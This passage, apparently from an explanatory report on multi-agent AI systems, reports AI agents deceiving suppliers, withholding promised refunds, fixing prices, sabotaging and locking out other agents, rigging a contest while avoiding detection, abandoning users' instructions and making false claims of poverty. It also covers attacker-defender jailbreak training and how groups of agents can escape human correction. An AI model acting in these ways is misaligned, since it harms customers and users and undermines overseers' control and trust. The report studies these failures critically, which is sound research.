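The sum runs over the stages of the task. S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, and max S_sub is the number taken by its slowest subagent. If the 20 companies need 60 steps of searching and the orchestrator needs one step to assign them, four subagents with 15 steps each finish in 16 critical steps. If three subagents have 10 steps each and the fourth has 30, the total is 31. The orchestrator therefore has a reason to divide the work evenly.

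Credit is harder to divide. Suppose three subagents find the right founders and the fourth makes some up, but the orchestrator notices and corrects the list. Rewarding the whole team would reinforce the fourth subagent's fabrications, just as a shared reward reinforced the robot that walked away from an apple. Moonshot avoids this by training only the orchestrator. According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, the subagents run on frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training, and the orchestrator's training treats their work as part of the environment. This also removes the moving-target problem, because only the orchestrator is learning, but the subagents learn nothing from working in the swarm.

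Moonshot tested the swarm on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts that are hard to find on the web, and on WideSearch, a test of gathering large collections of facts. The scores below come from Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* model card.

| Test | One agent | One agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not given | 79.0 |

Context management keeps the agent's working text from filling up, for example by discarding old search results. It accounts for 14.3 of the 17.8 points that separate the swarm from the plain single agent on BrowseComp, so the swarm's own contribution to accuracy there may be small. The gain in speed is clearer. According to *Kimi K2.5*, the swarm cut the time to a result by a factor of up to 4.5. Many agents were working at once, so the swarm may not have done less work in total.

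### Learning from games

Self-play works differently with language models because they can reason in words before they move. In *SPIRAL* (2025), one model played both sides of simple zero-sum games, including Kuhn poker. In this three-card game, each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and there is a single round of betting. If the opponent bets one chip, the pot grows to three. A player who calls adds one chip and wins with probability p, for an average gain of 3p − (1 − p) chips. The player should therefore call if p is above one in four.

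The seats in such games are often unequal. In noughts and crosses, say the player who moves first wins 60% of games, draws 10% and loses 30%. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first player averages +0.3 and the second −0.3. *SPIRAL*'s training method keeps a separate average for each game and seat, and subtracts it from the result:

A = R − b(game, seat)

A win from the first seat then counts as 0.7 and a win from the second as 1.3, so training rewards playing well rather than having the better seat. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

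Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning after training on Kuhn poker alone, with no mathematics problems. It also did better than a copy trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. The researchers think the model carried over habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

This is much more transfer than the hide-and-seek players showed, but unlike them, the model had already learned mathematics from text, and the game may only have taught it to use what it knew. Part of the gain may not come from the game. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that some earlier Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the reward was random. The comparison with imitation is therefore more informative than the overall improvement, because both copies began as the same model.

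In social-deduction games, agents also talk to each other. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sarkar, Xia and colleagues trained language models on a game based on *Among Us*. Crew members do jobs on a ship while a hidden imposter kills them. When they find a body, they discuss who did it and vote.

The researchers trained listening and speaking separately, much as Eccles and colleagues had done with signalling agents. A crew member learns to listen by predicting from the discussion who the imposter is. It learns to speak by earning a reward when its message makes the others more likely to suspect the imposter. If two listeners each suspect the imposter with probability 0.25, and a message raises this to 0.40 and 0.35, the speaker earns 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Unlike Jaques and colleagues' influence reward, which rewarded any change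 in what others did, this reward is given only for changes towards the truth.

The crews learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, and won about twice as often as crews trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. These gains in the game don't show that the models became better at other kinds of discussion. Made-up evidence also gets the same reward as real evidence if it points to the right player.

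### Attackers and defenders

Developers usually look for weaknesses in a finished model, train the model to resist the attacks they found, and then start again. The attacks are always aimed at an older version. Jaques was also among the authors of *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which trains both sides at once with a method called Self-RedTeam:

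1. The model, acting as attacker, rewrites a request so that it might get past a model's safeguards.
2. The same model, acting as defender, answers it.
3. A separate language model judges whether the answer is safe.
4. If it is unsafe, the attacker is rewarded and the defender penalised. If it is safe, the reverse happens.

Once the defender has learned to handle an attack, the attacker has to find another. By one measure, the resulting attacks were 21.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests designed to get around safeguards, the defender was 65.5% more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker. Letting both sides reason privately made the attacks even more varied and the defender less likely to refuse harmless requests.

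The researchers also proved that if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender will answer every request safely. This guarantee is limited because training may never reach that point, and "safely" means whatever the judge accepts. Training does not reward the attacker for an attack that fools both the defender and the judge, so it does not encourage the attacker to find more of them. The method also leaves one network that has been trained to write attacks, which is a reason to be careful about who can put it back in that role.

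### What each reward teaches besides the task

Anderson sorts the likely side effects by how developers reward the agents. Some have already appeared, while others are predictions.

| What the reward favours | Possible side effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the team | Agents defer too readily to other agents | Observed, though the cause is uncertain |
| An agent's own contribution | Agents claim credit, free-ride or hide their work | Predicted |
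| Doing better than rivals | Agents lie, form cartels and exploit others | Observed in a simulated business |
| Resisting manipulation by rivals | Agents also resist correction by people | Predicted |

A subagent is rewarded for carrying out another agent's instructions. Unless some training tasks include orders it should refuse, it has little reason to check whether the other agent has any right to give them. OpenAI believes that this kind of training helped make its agents defer to one another in 2026. Ngo's plan for teaching obedience had a similar weakness, because a worker trained under other programs might learn to obey only programs, not people.

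Anderson points out that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and that it would help to know whether they had similar training. If subagent training explains the behaviour, developers can change that training. It would be more worrying if agents had learned to coordinate this way simply because it helps them earn reward, since they could then learn it from almost any difficult task.

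Teams often work under limits on the length or number of their messages, which could make the messages harder for people to follow. Agents under such limits have a reason to leave out whatever their teammates don't need, including explanations that a human reader would need. Facebook's negotiating bots had already shown that rewarding agents for success does not by itself keep their language close to ordinary English.

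Rewarding each agent for its own contribution solves the credit problem only if somebody can judge the contributions accurately. Suppose some extra work adds 1 point to the team's reward, but the agent that does it loses 0.3 points because long outputs are penalized. If the judge can't tell who did the work and divides the reward equally, the agent receives 0.5 points in a team of two but only 0.25 in a team of four. In the larger team, it does better to let others do the work. If the judge relies on the agents' own accounts, an agent can gain by exaggerating its contribution.

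A developer could instead measure what the team loses when one agent is missing:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

Here G is the team's score and G₋ᵢ is its score without agent i. An agent no longer gains from empty boasts, but it does gain from hoarding information. If only one agent knows a password that the team needs, the team scores nothing without that agent, so the agent gets credit for the whole result. Anderson gives a similar example from automated research, where agents that can see one another's changes to the code might disguise their own work so that no other agent can take credit for it.

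Anderson doubts that adding another language model to penalise such behaviour would be enough. As long as the behaviour earns high rewards, training also favours doing it in ways the extra judge doesn't detect, and agents might even help one another hide it.

### Vending-Bench Arena

The best-documented side effect of competition appeared in a simulated vending-machine business built by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In Vending-Bench 2, the single-agent version, a model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and deals with customers. Its score is the money left at the end. According to TechFeed, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

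In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money. Customers nearly always buy the cheapest product. This market is much like the one in which Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs learned to collude, except that these agents can talk. *Andon Labs*, an overview of the company's tests, describes instructions under which the less profitable agents face shutdown at the end of the year. The models don't train during the test, so any misconduct comes from habits they already had or from the situation they are in.

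Andon Labs did not set out to study misconduct. Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that an ordinary business goal can make misconduct attractive even when nobody asks for it. For example, someone who gets away with tax fraud has more money.

Anthropic reported in its system card, a document developers publish about a model's tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors, exploited one that was desperate, and lied to suppliers about buying only from them. The model promised one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters". It also invited a competitor to join an arrangement to charge $2.50 for snacks and $3 for water.

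The instruction to "do what it takes to maximize profits" encouraged some of this. Anthropic was unsure how much the wording mattered, and advised developers to be careful with such phrases. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because other models behaved better in the same test. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests for faulty products and paid none of them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 paid them all. Opus 4.7 also invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers, while the quotes GPT-5.5 cited were real. GPT-5.5 still made more money in the Arena, although it also joined price cartels.

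### When Anthropic took the training out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 attributes part of the problem to training for Opus 4.7 that included business skills and resistance to hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs tested the new model and found no sign of the earlier deception or attempts to gain power over competitors. But the model was worse at business. The table gives final balances in the single-agent version at two levels of reasoning effort.

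| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. The missing training was meant to teach models to avoid fraud and negotiate prices.

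The drop in earnings at maximum effort probably overstates the effect of removing it. At that setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its notes more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that it lost information as a result. At high effort, Opus 4.8 earned 27% less than Opus 4.7, compared with 73% less at maximum effort.

The deception and the attempts to gain power disappeared with the training, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, if less often than earlier models. Anderson's claim that the misconduct disappeared is therefore too broad. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the simulation's rules allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. Calvano and colleagues' programs had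 enforced high prices in the same way, but without Opus 4.8's explicit agreements.

When Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, its reason usually seemed to be the risk of getting caught, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons. Opus 4.8 also often recognised that it was in a simulation. It sometimes took this as a reason to go ahead, since no real person would be hurt, and sometimes considered what punishments the simulation might contain. Its behaviour in the test is therefore an uncertain guide to how it would run a real business.

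Anthropic's explanation is credible because the company knows how it trained each model, and because honesty and business skill changed together when it removed the training. But other differences between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may also have mattered. A stronger test would compare two copies of one model that differed only in whether they received this training. The evidence also doesn't separate the effect of learning business skills from the effect of learning to resist hostile agents.

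Results from later models make it less likely that removing one kind of training fully fixed the behaviour. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the old behaviour had partly returned in Claude Fable 5. The model planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, and it told a supplier about a cheaper offer that didn't exist. Andon Labs found this very similar to the behaviour of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Fable 5 also justified its conduct to itself more than any other model the company had tested.

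In May, Anthropic said it was working on training to improve its models' business skills while keeping them honest. In July, Claude Opus 5 earned an average of $11,182 in the single-agent version, the highest score so far. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model also invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. In an Arena round that month, it made about $7,000, slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

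## Language-model agents left together in towns, workspaces and markets

Researchers also put already trained language models in a shared environment and watch what they do, as Andon Labs did with its vending machines. These experiments don't train the agents further or change their weights.

Many of these experiments descend from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues at Stanford had a language model play the residents of a small simulated town called Smallville. Each resident kept a written record of what it saw and did. The program scored the entries by importance, and the residents periodically reviewed them and added broader conclusions. This was enough to make them interact in a believably human way. Researchers have since focused more on whether agents work well together and obey rules than on whether they are believable.

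### Searching for flaws and building a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with the company's Claude models. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had the same instructions and its own virtual machine. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents search independently, each in a part of the code that the researchers chose.

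With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The team also processed more text, about 27 million tokens (words or parts of words) against 6.5 million, but it still found more flaws per million tokens, 9.9 against 3.2. However, about half of the flaws the team found were in code outside the core, which the independent agents had no instructions to search. If only flaws in the core code count, the team's rate falls to about 5 per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

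Much of the team's advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to search. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, which is a good reason to use both. The team's members also built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this way of working will eventually beat uncoordinated searching, but the experiment doesn't show that it already does.

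An agent that misses a flaw doesn't hold up the others, but programmers building a single product depend on one another. Anthropic therefore also gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some teams had to organise themselves, some had set roles, and some had a chief executive who handed out the work. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad, with confusing controls and a pace no human player could follow.

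The models did differ in how they handled shared code. An agent had to propose each change and get it merged into the team's version of the game. Agents running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files and made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. In teams of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files.

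Anthropic measured this with a score for code sharing. If an agent wrote a fraction oₖ of file k, its score is

Σ oₖ(1 − oₖ) / Σ oₖ

An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores 0.16/1.2 ≈ 0.13, while one that wrote a fifth of each file scores 0.8. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and shared files to a fair degree. Sonnet models are cheaper than Opus or Mythos models, so the ability to work on shared code didn't simply rise with general capability.

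### A flooded queue and a price floor

Copies of one model often make the same choice in the same situation. When 30 agents started work on the game at the same moment, 18 of them created code branches with the same name. Identical choices can do more harm than this when agents compete for something scarce.

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. An agent that asks for a slot 30 times a second may get ahead of one that asks once a minute. The agents set up programs that asked this rapidly, and flooded the system. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though it expects the benefit to depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

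Sellers that act alike can harm their customers. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them 10 wholesale, and each agent tried to maximise its own profit. In this kind of market, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to about 10.

When the agents had a private channel, one of them argued against a price war in the first round, and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they read one another's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to collude, while these agents had knowledge from the start of why a price war is bad for sellers.

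The written agreement is clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, since competitors can also end up charging the same. Anthropic reports no test like Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut. But Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that sellers could drift into keeping prices high without an explicit communication channel. Warning the agents not to collude often failed when collusion was profitable and nothing in the market prevented it.

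### Whom to believe

Agents that work together have to decide which of the others to trust. Anthropic tested whether a model could detect a liar while making 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. The model couldn't see the routes and relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had said. Nobody warned the model that a scout might be unreliable.

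Newer models did better. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

A second test required agents to trust information that only one of them had. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. For example, all four might know three good things about candidate A and one about candidate B, while each also knows one more good thing about B that the others don't. Each agent then sees three points for A and two for B, but together they have three for A and five for B. They will choose correctly only if each shares what it alone knows and takes the others' information seriously.

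Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right, so the models could weigh the evidence but failed to pool it. Huang and colleagues found that agents conformed in group discussions, where the majority could prevail even when the moderator initially disagreed. Agents also dropped plans that met the required standards in order to follow a supposed authority.

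More suspicion would help with the first test, where the scout who contradicts the others is lying, but hurt with the second, where the group member who contradicts the others may be the only one with the decisive fact. Anthropic points out that people rely on institutions as well as judgement to tell these cases apart. A seller with a reputation has something to lose by lying, and a court discounts testimony from interested parties but can still protect a lone witness. Agents that have just met have no such institutions.

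### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic based its next experiment on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They worked on one shared machine for up to four hours and started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and responded with sabotage. They locked one another out of the machine, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised their own. Some runs ended when one agent took control by force, and others when all but one gave up. In the best runs, the agents realised they had received conflicting orders, apologised, removed the harmful programs and asked a person to decide.

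Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. But in some of the Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out before giving back control. Being more capable had also made the agents quicker to use force. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating.

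That conclusion needs some qualification, because Mythos 5 was also the best at detecting the liar and at pooling facts. The results better fit the view that capability helps in some situations but does not guarantee cooperation.

Anthropic suspects that it matters whether a model considers what the other agents want and how they will react, and whether a model that can work for hours unsupervised also has the judgement to stop and ask a person. An agent that finds its work deleted, for example, can conclude that it has an enemy or that a colleague has different orders. If it assumes an enemy and retaliates, the colleague will conclude the same about it. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating. Anthropic's explanation fits the transcripts, but the models differ in many other ways. Researchers could test it directly by telling the agents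 about one another's orders at the start and seeing whether the older models still fought.

Understanding what others want can also help an agent to outmanoeuvre them. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest between the three versions of the program and keep the fastest. The agent writing the Rust version looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught. The other two accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. The contest was much better than sabotage, but none of the users had agreed to it.

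### Five simulated towns

Anthropic's experiments lasted hours, while Emergence AI left agents together for 15 days in five copies of a simulated town, with ten agents in each. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four. The agents could visit more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station. They could write blogs, pass laws with 70% approval and pay one another in credits. They lost energy constantly, had to spend credits to recharge, and died if their energy reached zero. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson.

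The figures below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The GPT-5-mini agents died because they neglected to do what they needed to survive. In the mixed town, the number of crimes levelled off, which the company thinks may be a sign that a varied population restrains escalation. But seven of the ten agents had died, so only three were left to commit crimes.

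The Claude town was peaceful, but its agents were not especially honest. The company's technical paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), compared what agents said about their finances with the town's records. It confirmed 18 false claims of poverty in the Claude town, more than in any other. An agent would announce that it had no credits and was about to shut down when it still had credits. The count somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a lie told to five agents counts as five. The Claude agents also cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals.

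Emergence AI draws most attention to the Claude agents, which committed no crimes in a town of their own but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The company argues that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours, so safety is a property of the whole population and not just of the model.

There is little evidence for this. Akkil and colleagues counted three violations in the 8,168 actions of the town's two Claude agents, all by one agent, Kade. Kade threatened once and stole twice from a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. This looks more like retaliation than the adoption of a local custom. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the all-Claude town, so the experiment doesn't show how Kade would have reacted to the same provocation there.

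The Grok agents changed more, and for the better. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Here too there are other possible explanations, because the Grok agents in the mixed town had only three of the ten roles, and the role of "conflict mediator", whose instructions recommended physical confrontation, went to a Gemini agent.

### How much the towns can show

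Emergence AI ran each town several times and says the broad outcome was the same, but its figures come from one run per town. The crimes within a run are also not independent. In the Grok town, one agent punched another on the first day, the victim hit back at once, and other agents were making threats and stealing within about 75 minutes. Without that first punch, the town's crime total might have been quite different. The models were also cheaper versions rather than each company's best, and Akkil and colleagues say the results are not a ranking.

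The tools may have mattered as much as the models. Every agent had ready-made commands for punching, stealing and arson, which the designers included to create moral dilemmas. The instructions described violence as criminal, but also listed punching and intimidation among the ways agents could gain the influence they needed. The description of the arson command told agents to use it only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which a language model can interpret as a prompt to play such a character.

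The roles also encouraged drama. Kade's instructions were to take risks that others avoided, and an intelligence specialist's were to take what it could. Agents that treat the town as fiction may do things there that they wouldn't do with a real company's accounts. Role-play can't explain everything, because all the towns had the same roles and tools, yet the Claude agents never used the criminal commands in theirs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of differences between models in such a setting than of how often any of them would commit crimes outside it.

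According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers believe the agents turned to crime because they had time to develop distinct personalities. That may partly explain the Gemini town, where crimes accumulated for two weeks, but it doesn't fit the Grok town, where five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

### Organisations less ethical than their members

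The town simulations don't make clear whether good agents behave worse in a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents that ran on the same model and worked towards one goal.

Ten of the tasks were for a consultancy whose agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and communicated by email. The researchers based these tasks on US agencies' actions against companies. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had achieved through discriminatory lending. The remaining two tasks were for a software team. One was to recommend news articles from a dataset in which false stories attracted more views. The other was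 to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations served the business goals better than the single agent but scored lower on ethics, which for the consultancy meant following the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. The single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher on ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. The single agent refused more tasks, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but the difference was still 2.27 points without refusals. A language model gave these scores, so the researchers also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing whether the single agent or an organisation had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 1, these raters gave the single agent 0.72 and the organisations 0.38.

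Shen and colleagues read the agents' exchanges and found two main reasons. One was that when a task is divided, each agent sees only some of its consequences. An agent that only calculates a bank's projected profits has little reason to ask which customers the bank is turning away, whereas an agent that writes the whole proposal has to consider both. The other was that the agents failed to correct one another. In the consultancy, other agents ignored those that raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them. In the software team, one agent proposed a way of maximising misinformation, and the agent reviewing the proposal approved it, despite having written a more balanced program itself.

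The researchers then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower the organisations scored on ethics than the single agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In two of the three settings the gap nearly disappeared. In the third, both the single agent and the organisation behaved better than before, but the gap between them did not shrink. Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, as Opus 4.1 had. GPT-4.1 showed little or none, partly because it scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. Organisations of agents are therefore not always less ethical than their members, and better training of the individual model can help a lot. But a developer can't rely on that training alone and would have to test the organisation as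 well.

### Corrigible alone but not together

A group of agents can also fail to be corrigible even when each member is, as Anderson argued, and *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for this.

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the agent off. Suppose the agent thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person can tell whether the action would help or harm, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the person will switch the agent off when the action would do harm. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to wait.

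People make mistakes, which weakens this reason. Let μ be the agent's average estimate of the action's value, σ its uncertainty (the standard deviation of a bell curve), and β a measure of how often the person errs. The agent waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent that is too sure of itself, or that trusts the person too little, won't wait.

Agrawal and colleagues then imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to the undersea cable network. Each system can act immediately, wait for its government or switch off. The table gives the payoff to one of the systems.

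| | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts** | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Waits** | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| **Switches off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the other system is off, a system gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so each system is corrigible by itself. If both wait, the governments can coordinate and each system gets 6. But a system that expects the other to act gets 3 for acting too and 2 for waiting. It is therefore stable for both to wait or for both to act, just as the two hunters can settle on either stags or hares.

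With these payoffs, waiting is the better choice if a system estimates a more than one in three chance that the other will wait. That condition is fairly easy to meet, but the designers of a defence system may tell it to assume the worst. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents with incompatible orders assumed that the others were hostile without being told to.

Rivalry isn't necessary for the problem to arise. In the more general version of the argument, all the agents and the person share the same payoff. If the value of two actions together is simply the sum of their separate values, agents that would wait alone will also wait together, however many there are. Otherwise, an agent that expects another to act has to consider what its own action would add:

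z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two actions taken separately, and f is their value together. Suppose σ and β are both 1, so that an agent waits if its estimate is no more than 0.5. An agent that values its own action at 0.4 will wait. If the two actions together bring an extra benefit of 0.15, the same agent values its contribution at 0.55 when it expects the other to act, and goes ahead without asking. It has become just confident enough to think that a mistaken veto would cost more than a correct one would save.

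This proves that corrigibility can fail to carry over from agents to groups, but not that it usually does. Agrawal and colleagues set a strict standard, calling a group incorrigible if even one stable outcome has an agent that prefers not to wait. Their agents also have fixed beliefs and can't talk to each other. Talking might help agents agree to wait, or let them manipulate one another. Developers could reward agents for waiting, or divide up the work so that the value of each agent's action depends as little as possible on what the others do. They would also need to test what an agent does when it expects others to act, because testing each agent with the others switched off would miss both of these failures.

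## Language models that face copies of themselves

In the off-switch game, whether an agent waited for a person depended on what it expected the other agents to do. When an agent meets a copy of itself that runs on the same weights and sees much the same situation, the copy will probably do what the agent does. The agent can therefore predict the copy's behaviour with its self-model, which it uses to predict its own.

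### Why copies might cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. But if two copies are certain to make the same choice, each gets −1 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect, so cooperating is better, even if they exchange no messages.

Philosophers disagree about this argument. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice brings about. Its choice doesn't change the copy's, so it should defect. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should also consider what its choice is evidence of. If it cooperates, the copy has probably cooperated too, so it should cooperate. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and these agents follow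 evidential decision theory. The theory also covers agents that are merely similar, perhaps because they separately arrived at the same solution to a task.

Suppose an agent thinks that a similar agent will make the same choice as it does with probability s, and will otherwise defect. A lone cooperator gets −5, so on the evidential view cooperating is worth

−1 × s − 5 × (1 − s) = 4s − 5

and defecting is worth −3, so cooperating is better if s is more than one half. If the agent instead expects the other to do the opposite whenever it doesn't do the same, defecting sometimes brings 0, and s has to exceed 5/7, or about 71%.

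The same similarity leads copies to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of problems wrong and a reviewer misses 10% of errors. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, 1% of all answers are wrong and get past the reviewer. If the reviewer is a copy that fails on exactly the same problems, it misses every error, so 10% of all answers are wrong and get past it.

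### Telling a model that it is playing itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models behave differently when they think they face themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players get 10 points each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If a player contributes C and the pot holds T, the player's reward is

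(10 − C) + 1.6T / 2

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so a selfish player keeps everything. But each player gets 16 points if both contribute everything and only 10 if neither contributes, so copies that expected to act alike would contribute everything.

The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. They told each model to put collective welfare first, told it to maximise its own points, or gave it only the rules. They also told it that its opponent was either "another AI agent" or, falsely, the model itself. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when told it was playing itself.

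| Model | Both told to be collective | Both given only the rules | Both told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

When the two players had different instructions, the largest change was about 4 points. The increase among selfish players fits the argument about copies, but the decrease among collective players doesn't, since contributing everything was best for the pair whoever the partner was. Sonnet 4 was reminded of its opponent's name every round. Its responses occasionally treated the reminder as significant, and one included a complaint about an "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing".

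Long and Teplica therefore repeated the experiment with new wording, without the reminders, and without asking the models to explain their choices. No average changed by more than 1.3 points, and some changes reversed direction. In a third experiment, four real copies played together. Sonnet 4 with collective instructions gave up to 2.5 points more when it knew about the copies, whereas it had given less in the first experiment. The opponent's name clearly affected these models, but the direction of the effect depended on the set-up. The models seldom mentioned playing themselves when they explained their moves.

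### Similar agents, forks and continuations

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tests the argument more directly. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the two players were. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, so they seem to have followed something like the evidential argument rather than simply being kind.

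Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100%, typically treating the other player as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and less at higher scores, and GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

The models were poor at judging whether a score was meaningful. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to the score when Kundu and colleagues told them it came from comparing random coin tosses. Someone could exploit such a model by showing it a made-up score and then defecting.

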